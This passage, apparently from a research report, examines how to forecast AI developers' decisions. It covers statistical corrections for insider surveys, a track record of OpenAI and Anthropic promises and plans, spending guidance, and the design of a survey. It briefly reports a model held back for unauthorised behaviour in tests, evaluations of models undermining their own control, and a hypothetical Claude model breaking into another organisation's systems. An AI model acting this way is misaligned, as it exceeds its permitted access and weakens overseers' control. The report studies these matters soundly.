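The false alarm rate matters most here. If insiders say yes half the time when no release follows, instead of a quarter of the time, the forecast falls from 58 to 41 percent. If they say yes before 95 percent of actual releases instead of 80 percent, the forecast rises by only 4 points. The base rate also matters. With the original guesses for the other two rates, a base rate of 10 percent gives a forecast of 26 percent, and a base rate of 50 percent gives 76 percent.

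False alarms are hard to count. The public sees every general release, but if a company drops a model it never announced, outsiders won't know that its engineers had expected to ship it. A forecaster who collects only visible cases will probably set f too low and become overconfident. Interviews with former employees about cancelled projects could help, though people's memories of what they expected are unreliable.

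A forecaster who is unsure about f can use its average. If f is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent, the average is 30 percent, which gives a forecast of 53 percent. Averaging the forecasts for the two cases, 77 and 41 percent, gives 59 percent, which is too high because a yes is evidence that insiders say yes easily.

In Juster's data, 13 of the 67 households that bought a car (19 percent) had said they would definitely or probably do so within six months, as had 13 of the 328 that did not buy (4 percent). A yes therefore multiplies the odds of a purchase by 4.9. With the survey's base rate of 17 percent, Bayes' rule gives a 50 percent chance of a purchase, which is the conversion rate of the 26 households that said yes. Splitting the conversion rate in this way lets the forecaster change the base rate. In a population where 30 percent buy cars, the same answer would imply a 68 percent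 chance, provided that buyers and non-buyers there answer in the same way.

### How much sixty employees know

In the example above, the insiders' answer counts as one piece of evidence. Repeating the update for each employee would be a serious mistake. If five people said yes, this would multiply the odds by 3.2 five times and raise the forecast from 30 to 99 percent, even if all five had read the same product plan.

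Suppose that each employee's estimate has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two employees have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Averaging m independent estimates gives a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of respondents:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 60 employees and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number of independent answers, m, is 60/30.5, or about two. However many people answer, m never exceeds 1/ρ. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler examined this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

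| Correlation of errors | 5 respondents | 20 respondents | 60 respondents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 60 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Employees' errors are correlated because they attend the same meetings, hear the same official date and share hopes for the company. An unforeseen event, such as a security incident, also makes them all wrong in the same direction. The value of 0.5 for ρ is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured ρ inside an AI developer. Measuring it would require many employees' forecasts of many decisions.

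The formula still helps in choosing respondents. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth 3.6 independent forecasters, which is more than 60 people are worth if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher who can interview only a few people should therefore look for those who learn different things, such as a safety tester, someone who plans computing capacity and someone who negotiates with customers. Extra respondents from the same team improve the estimate of what that team believes, but add little information about the release. Averaging also does not correct a constant bias, such as a habit of expecting every launch a month too early.

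### Insiders together with outsiders

Adding outside forecasters can improve an estimate more than surveying another 50 employees, because outsiders tend to make different mistakes than employees do. Armstrong and colleagues expect combining forecasts to help most when the forecasts use different data and methods, and they advise weighting them equally unless there is a strong case for unequal weights.

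John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). If two unbiased forecasts have typical errors (standard deviations) of σ₁ and σ₂ with a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the first is:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the insiders' pooled forecast has a typical error of 15 percentage points, the outsiders' has a typical error of 20, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The best weight on the insiders is then 0.70, which gives the combined forecast a typical error of 13.6 points. Equal weights are nearly as good, at 14.2 points. To improve on them, a forecaster would have to estimate both typical errors and the correlation from a handful of past decisions, and mistakes in those estimates could easily raise the combined forecast's typical error by more than 0.6 points.

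An equally weighted forecast can be less accurate than the insiders' alone if the outsiders mostly repeat what insiders have told the press. With a correlation of 0.8, its typical error is 16.6 points, compared with 15 for the insiders. Outsiders should therefore write down their forecasts before they see the survey, and say how much they relied on the company's statements.

The forecaster should also correct the insiders' answers before averaging, since otherwise half of their optimism remains in the result. A forecaster who has already used the outsiders' 30 percent as the base rate in Bayes' rule should not average the resulting 58 percent with 30 percent, because that would count the outsiders' forecast twice.

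Someone without a stake in the launch should combine the answers. *New product forecasting*, part of a forecasting textbook, describes a similar problem with salespeople. They know their customers best, but some may forecast low sales if managers will judge them against the forecast, and others are so enthusiastic that they forecast too much. The textbook recommends separating the people who make forecasts from those who use them. A launch manager at an AI developer has useful information about the date but should not decide how much weight that information gets.

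### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

Averaging employees' probabilities can make a forecast too cautious. Suppose two employees know the base rate of 30 percent, and each has also seen a favourable sign that multiplies the odds by 3.2. Each says 58 percent, so their average is also 58 percent. That is right if they saw the same sign. But if they saw different signs that are independent given the outcome, someone who knew both would say 81 percent.

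In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron and colleagues give two reasons to push pooled forecasts towards 0 or 1. First, each forecaster sensibly stays nearer 50 percent to allow for what they don't know, although others in the group may know it. Second, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so someone who ought to say 95 percent can err much further downwards than upwards, and random errors pull the average towards the middle. Taking the median instead of the mean avoids the second problem but not the first.

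A common adjustment replaces the pooled forecast p with pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]. Values of a above 1 move the forecast away from 50 percent, so with a = 2 a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. For rare events, this can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose pauses have a base rate of 10 percent, and two employees with separate evidence each put the chance of one at 30 percent. Since both have evidence that a pause is more likely than usual, their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 62 percent. The formula with a = 2 instead lowers the pooled forecast from 30 percent to 16 percent.

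It is therefore better to push away from the base rate:

adjusted odds = base odds × (pooled odds / base odds)ᵃ

If the respondents hold *a* separate, equally strong pieces of evidence, this gives the right answer in both examples, 81 and 62 percent. If they all rely on the same evidence, *a* should be 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. If they are overconfident, *a* should be below 1, which moves the forecast back towards the base rate.

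For employees of one AI developer, a value of 1 or less is usually safer, because their evidence overlaps heavily and people tend to overestimate their chances of carrying out their plans. A push is easier to justify when respondents cannot see each other's information, or when insiders and well-informed outsiders independently give estimates on the same side of the base rate. To check for overlap, a researcher can ask each respondent for the main fact behind their answer. A push is fairly well justified if one employee mentions a passed security test and the other a signed customer contract, but not if both mention the chief executive's announcement. If the forecaster still thinks shared and separate evidence are equally likely, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is midway between 58 and 81 percent, or about 70 percent.

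## What AI developers said they would do and what they did

To correct insiders' answers, a forecaster needs a record of earlier statements and their outcomes. Nobody appears to keep one for AI developers, so the forecaster has to assemble it from posts, interviews, policies and filings. The table lists ten statements by OpenAI and Anthropic and their outcomes as of 30 November 2026. The share of kept statements in the table is not a base rate, because these are well-known cases rather than a random sample. On-time launches get little coverage as kept promises, and most plans are never made public.

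| Date and company | Statement | Horizon | Outcome | What intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, OpenAI | Commitment: 20% of the computing power secured so far will go to alignment research | Four years | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024; the period ends in July 2027 | Other demands for computing power, according to press reports |
| September 2023, Anthropic | Commitment: pause if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities | None | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | Rivals' progress |
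| February 2025, OpenAI | Intention: release GPT-4.5, then GPT-5 | "Weeks" and "months" | Released after 15 days and just under six months | Difficulties in putting GPT-5 together |
| February 2025, OpenAI | Intention: no separate release of the model o3 | Open | OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 | The same difficulties |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Intention: release an open-weight model | "The coming months" | Released in August 2025 after two delays | Safety tests and work on quality |
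| October 2025, OpenAI | Intention: build an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded | Nothing known |
| Internal plan, OpenAI | Intention: release GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | OpenAI held it back in September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| September 2026, Anthropic | Commitment: employee-like access for outside evaluators | None | Six evaluators had it by 15 October, with exceptions | Confidentiality |
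| September 2026, OpenAI | Commitment: the same | None | A pilot with narrower access began in November | Probably confidentiality |
| Internal plan, Anthropic | Intention: start pretraining the next model | November 2026 | Moved to January 2027 | Work on security and alignment |

### Release plans

OpenAI largely kept to the release dates it gave in early 2025, but it reversed a decision about which models to release. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4.5 would come out within weeks and GPT-5 within months, and that the company would no longer release its reasoning model o3 on its own. In April he said that o3 would come out after all, in a couple of weeks, because GPT-5 was proving harder to put together than expected and OpenAI wanted enough computing capacity to serve it. o3 came out 12 days later, and GPT-5 followed in August.

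In April 2025 Altman promised that OpenAI would release an open-weight model "in the coming months". Anyone can download and run such a model, because the developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI delayed the release in June and again in July, a few days before the new date. Silicon UK called the second delay indefinite, because Altman was "not yet sure" how long the extra safety tests would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 25 days after announcing that delay, so it would have been a mistake to take "indefinite" to mean that the model was probably cancelled.

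Altman said that nobody can recall weights after their release, which is a good reason to test an open-weight model for longer than one that stays on the company's servers. Aidan Clark, who led the team, gave a broader reason, saying he wanted a model the team was proud of "along every axis", which could include performance as well as safety. The two reasons could both be true, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to safety.

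Whether OpenAI kept its April plan depends on what "the coming months" means. A forecasting question with a 30 June deadline would have resolved as no, and one with a 30 September deadline as yes. Altman's wording was a poor basis for a forecast because it allowed for both delays without becoming false.

A safety test led OpenAI to delay its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

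In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that the company might fail completely. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern, which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's announcement had given a date but no test of success, and nobody outside OpenAI has assessed the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI now reports strong progress towards the 2028 goal. That goal would be easier to check if the company published its criterion beforehand.

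### Promises of computing power and restraint

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged to spend on the problem, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything like that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had at times struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups.

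Many people regard this as a broken promise, and the reports support them as far as the team is concerned. Whether OpenAI will keep the pledge itself is harder to judge. The pledge runs until July 2027 and covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which is little compared with what the company uses now. Alignment research elsewhere in OpenAI could well use more than that by the deadline, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check.

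Anthropic, by contrast, removed its commitment to pause before ever openly applying it. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change publicly and before facing a decision under the commitment. Neither the old commitment nor its removal would have been a good basis for forecasting the training delay that followed.

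Even when a commitment stays in force, its effect depends on who judges whether its condition has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial of programmers' working time, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought the models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Two groups with access to internal data could therefore disagree about whether the condition had been met, so a forecast of what Anthropic will do depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

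### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees, but neither gave a date. By the end of November both companies had evaluators at work, so a forecasting question on whether they would host evaluators in 2026 would resolve as yes. Whether those evaluators had the promised level of access is more disputed.

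Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and that Anthropic cannot veto a METR publication. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it considers them justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with this access. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

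An earlier METR project, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal data and interviews with staff. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risk. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that the project was separate from the September promise. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

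OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the means of controlling them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

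Critics say this pilot falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

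The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it does not fulfil the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he praises the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI tied the programme to the voluntary accord it signed at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. On present evidence he is right about the access. But Altman gave no deadline, so OpenAI can describe the pilot as a first step, and a forecaster would have to add one to score the promise as broken. Mowshowitz believes that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. An engineer could have foreseen that difficulty in September.

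### Plans that only the company can see

Anthropic has given two accounts of its pretraining delay. Its October prospectus put the delay at more than a month. The purpose, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, was to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. On 30 November Amodei published his account, which *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full. He said the delay would be "at least six weeks" and was meant to improve alignment as well as security. He also said that no incident had prompted it. He was prepared to postpone the training further, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

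The two accounts are compatible, though the second adds a reason. Outsiders first heard of the planned November start after Anthropic had given it up, so they could not have forecast whether the plan would hold. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal liability, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, but that does not show how firm the November date was or what the company would otherwise have done with its computers.

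Some plans become public only when they change, which makes developers seem to change their plans more often than they do. Suppose a company makes 20 internal plans, keeps 15 and changes five. If it announces two of the changes and none of the plans it kept, outsiders see two plans, both changed, although the company changed only 25 percent of its plans. Companies also choose which delays to explain. Because delaying for safety makes a developer look better than delaying after a failed training run, public cases probably overstate how often caution is the cause.

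Some new statements will be no easier to check. Anthropic has said that after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, that Anthropic decides which work falls into those categories, and that Amodei did not say anyone would check whether the company waits. An outsider could forecast an 80 percent chance that Anthropic keeps this rule for a year, but nobody could score that forecast from public information.

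Anthropic's hold on general release is easier to observe but hard to interpret. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, with Amodei speaking of "costly delays", but has continued to release models in recent months. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It describes the hold as covering some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that catch misuse. These accounts can both be true, but without a list of the models on hold, outsiders cannot tell a held model from an unfinished one.

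The newsletter also argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising, but admits that it cannot prove intent. Anthropic launched so many products in 2026, and took so many steps towards its share sale, that a warning in almost any month would have fallen close to one. It is equally hard to establish how much Anthropic gave up through its restraint. Amodei has written that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months, but this is his own estimate.

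Even the prospectus was an imperfect guide to what Anthropic did next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would host evaluators but would otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry. About a month later, the company adopted the 14-day rule on its own. The rule burdens Anthropic far less than a real slowdown would, so his reading may still prove right on larger matters.

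Evaluators inside the companies could let outsiders see some of these plans. The METR assessment disclosed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. If Anthropic agreed, evaluators could record planned starting dates in advance and publish them with the actual dates once they were no longer sensitive.

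### Spending guidance

Every quarter, large listed companies tell investors how much they expect to spend on data centres and other equipment. These company-wide figures include some spending unrelated to AI, but the companies later publish what they spent, so these are the best-documented plans in the AI industry. The table shows the figures that Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon gave investors, in billions of dollars.

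| Company | First figure for 2025 | Figure in October 2025 | Spent in 2025 | First figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60–65 | 70–72 | 72 | 115–135 |
| Alphabet | about 75 | 91–93 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | about 105 | about 125 | about 130 | about 200 |

All three spent 15 to 24 percent more than the midpoint of the range they first gave. By October, their forecasts were off by about 4 percent or less, partly because most of the year was over and the companies had already signed contracts and ordered equipment.

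Microsoft's financial year ends in June, which makes its spending hard to compare with that of the other developers. In January 2025 it said it was on course to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. It spent about $88 billion that year, but this figure covers all capital spending, not just AI data centres. It first expected spending to grow more slowly the following year, then said in October 2025 that it would grow faster. It spent about $72 billion in the first half of that year.

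None of the four companies spent less than it had planned, so averaging their plans would not have removed the error. Demand for computing power exceeded all their expectations. A realisation function with a term for unexpected demand would have raised all four forecasts if the forecaster had learned of the demand in time.

Adjusting the first figures for 2026 by the overspending of 2025 would give about $220 billion for Alphabet and nearly $250 billion for Amazon. By July 2026 the companies had raised their own figures, Alphabet to $195–205 billion and Amazon to about $220 billion, so the correction was at least in the right direction. However, it is based on a single year in which demand was unexpectedly high. If demand fell, the same correction would make the forecast worse, as happened to the Australian projections after the mining boom.

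### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report their models' limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of AI companies' promises. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each.

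A company scored 1 if the researchers found enough evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024, and 0 if they did not. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that scored 0 may have kept its word without publishing anything about it. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed behaviour, because a company that scored 1 may have been doing the same thing already. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services hinders the detection of abuse.

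Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team then settled the rest. About half of the final scores were 1, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, which makes the initial agreement moderate. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Some commitments also suited several later signatories badly, because these companies mostly do not build large models and had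 few weights to protect.

Scores varied even more from one promise to another.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every listed type of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
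| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, the weakest result among the eight commitments. The paper's results also give this average as 22.9 percent, but eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so it could not exceed 20.8 percent. Some secrecy about security measures is justified, because a full description could help a thief. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report faults, where secrecy is hard to justify because a reward works only if people know about it. They averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks.

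The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of how predictable these scores were. A reader who treated every promise as certain to leave public evidence would have had a Brier score of 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Knowing each company's average would have brought the Brier score down to 0.21, and knowing each indicator's average to about 0.16. These last two figures overstate how well anyone could have predicted the scores, because they use the results themselves. They still indicate that the scores depended more on what was promised than on which company promised it. Companies readily published what helps to sell a model, such as its abilities, but much less about measures that customers do not see.

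The 53 percent score depends heavily on what companies chose to publish, and the White House commitments had no deadlines or agreed tests, so the score is not the chance that an AI company will keep its next commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would show success, and require companies to report on their progress, all of which a forecaster also needs to write a resolution criterion.

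### Which way plans change

In these cases, companies were usually more cautious about releasing or training models than they had planned, but less restrained or open than they had promised. OpenAI released its open-weight model late and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed pretraining. But Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause, OpenAI's alignment team reportedly did not get the computing power it was promised, and evaluators received less access than Altman had promised. Both patterns may arise because companies state what they would like to do and then usually meet obstacles they did not allow for. If so, these cases don't show that developers are generally more or less cautious than they say. A forecaster would do better to lower the probability both that a launch will come on time and that a company will fully keep a safety promise.

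There are exceptions. Companies spent more than they had planned, and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 went further than its published rules required. Release plans may also have shifted towards caution less than they appear to have, if companies announce safety delays more readily than other delays.

Test results and security work account for most of the recent changes. Competition contributed to the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. It can also prompt new plans, as when OpenAI began to talk about an open-weight model soon after the success of cheap open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Government pressure is harder to assess. Mowshowitz writes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit evaluators, while in ITPro's view political pressure did. The drivers in the table are mostly the companies' own explanations, and a company has little reason to mention a customer's complaint or a dispute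 between executives.

The ten cases are also not fully independent. Five of the outcomes date from September to November 2026, when incidents involving AI agents had put every developer under pressure and the companies were watching each other. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model and Anthropic's decision to spend longer on security may therefore partly share a cause.

When a company postpones a model, its staff usually still want to release it, so a forecaster can move the expected release date later and keep a high probability for the longer horizon. Someone who gave the open-weight model a 30 percent chance of release by the end of June 2025 and an 85 percent chance by the end of September would have done well on both forecasts.

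A policy change does more damage to forecasts, because it undermines every forecast that relied on the old rule. In January 2026, an Anthropic employee could have accurately explained what the company had committed to do if its safeguards fell behind. A month later, that explanation no longer described the company's policy for any future model. Forecasts based on a company's rules should therefore account for the chance that the rules will change before the decision is made.

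Cancellations are hard to recognise at first because companies tend to call them delays. OpenAI described its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, but about a month later Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2. If OpenAI releases 6.2 and never releases 6.1, it will have cancelled the version it planned and given customers a newer one. A question about the release of "GPT-6.1 Astra" would then resolve as no, even though a question about OpenAI's next flagship model would resolve as yes.

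## Surveying AI practitioners about coming decisions

Chief executives made most of the public statements about AI developers' plans. Lower-level employees may see a delay coming earlier, but a forecaster can learn what they expect only by asking them. Several groups have surveyed people at AI companies since 2023, mostly on topics other than their company's next decision.

### What earlier surveys asked

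*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts on what developers should do. Almost all (98 percent) agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before deployment. Support was weakest for notifying other laboratories, at 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers suspect that the statements drew more agreement because they did not specify how a company should carry out each practice. The procedure is a good model for a forecasting survey because it took respondents a median of 11 minutes and collected names and opinions on separate forms.

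In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked companies about their current practices. Among Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI, one company reported no formal risk management requirements for using new models internally, and another reported requirements less strict than those for external release. However, one answer option described an intention, a written plan to start logging internal use once models reached a certain capability.

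OpenAI's reply also said that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Scoring this against the rewrite that began in August 2026 would require deciding whether starting a rewrite counts as an update, and which date counts as the date a model reached that level. A resolution criterion written in 2025 could have settled both points.

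AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, surveys employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them. It has promised to publish a report. The answers could help explain why a warning did or did not reach managers, but they will not show how likely managers are to act on it.

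Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some feared executives would choose profits over safety. Forecasters can't turn "many" into a percentage without knowing how many employees were asked. An employee who considers a release unsafe may also think it 90 percent likely to happen. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but no later decision could contradict that statement because it says only "may".

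In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate the technology and slow its development, according to CNN's *Gambling with our lives*. The letter describes what the signers think should happen.

Some employees have given probabilities, though for much larger questions. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and another at 10 percent or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

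The same article mentions a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a group that regularly surveys AI researchers. The 1,489 respondents put the chance that humanity would go extinct or suffer permanent and severe disempowerment at a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a conditional forecast. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts judged how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do over five years, in two scenarios. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million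 deaths. Assuming organisations and governments adopted pragmatic safeguards, the experts still gave five risks a chance above 10 percent.

Turning these answers into an overall forecast of harm would also require the probability that developers and governments adopt the safeguards. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The five-year period ends in 2030, and at most one of the two scenarios can have happened by then.

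Forecasting platforms have asked directly about company decisions. Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, has asked when OpenAI would release particular models. AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI progress, asked people to forecast the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes people from industry, but it mostly forecasts AI's abilities, adoption and effects.

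| Source | Who answers | Kind of answer | Scored against companies' later decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Experts inside and outside companies | Norm | Contains no forecast to score |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies | Report, with an option for an intention and one stated expectation | Apparently not |
| AIWI | Employees | Concern and report | Asks for no forecast |
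| Mills | Unnamed sources | Concern | Contains no probability to score |
| Letter of July 2026 | Employees | Norm | Contains no forecast to score |
| Palisade's interviews | Current and former employees | Concern, with some forecasts of extinction | No, since the forecasts are not about decisions |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts, mostly outsiders | Forecasts under two scenarios | No, since the forecasts are not about decisions |
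| Metaculus | Volunteers | Forecast | Yes, but not separately for insiders |

Nobody appears to have asked a defined group of practitioners to estimate the probabilities of their employer's next decisions and then scored the answers against what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It concluded that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge calibration, and recommended more questions conditional on decisions. Language models drafted most of that report, and researchers directed and checked the work.

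### A question about one release

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Anthropic will make a new frontier model, more capable than those it already offers, generally available by 31 March 2027. The company was holding back such releases in November 2026, and the public will be able to see when it resumes them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the hold would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which are programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm.

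Respondents could easily confuse this decision with Anthropic's decisions to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and to limit employees' use of a third model. Johnson treats the six weeks as a delay to a release. Nolan (2026) describes a delay to training, but the article's headline is *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A model that only starts pretraining in January is unlikely to be on sale by March, so the question concerns models that Anthropic has already trained or nearly finished.

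The main question could read as follows.

> What is the percent chance that Anthropic will make a new frontier model generally available between 15 December 2026 and 31 March 2027?
>
> - A model is **new** if it was not generally available on 15 December 2026, even if selected customers already had it.
> - It is a **frontier model** if Anthropic describes it in its launch documents as more capable overall than every model the company had previously made generally available. If Anthropic does not make this comparison, we will use the independent index named below.
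> - It is **generally available** if anyone in the United States with an ordinary paid account can use it without applying. It still counts if its safeguards block some requests, or if Anthropic withdraws it later.

Two judges who have not seen the forecasts would decide the outcome from published documents, and a third would settle any disagreement. The judges should first practise on past launches to find vague wording, which caused much of the disagreement in scoring the White House commitments. If they can't agree whether one of Anthropic's autumn launches would have counted, the researcher should rewrite the definition before collecting any forecasts.

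### Conditional versions

The researcher would ask for the overall chance first, so that the conditions don't influence it. Each respondent would then answer the same question under three conditions:

- "Suppose you learn that by 28 February another developer has made a model generally available that ranks above all of Anthropic's generally available models on the named index."
- "Suppose you learn that by 28 February Anthropic or a government agency has confirmed that a Claude model broke into another organisation's systems after 15 December."
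- "Suppose you learn that neither has happened by 28 February."

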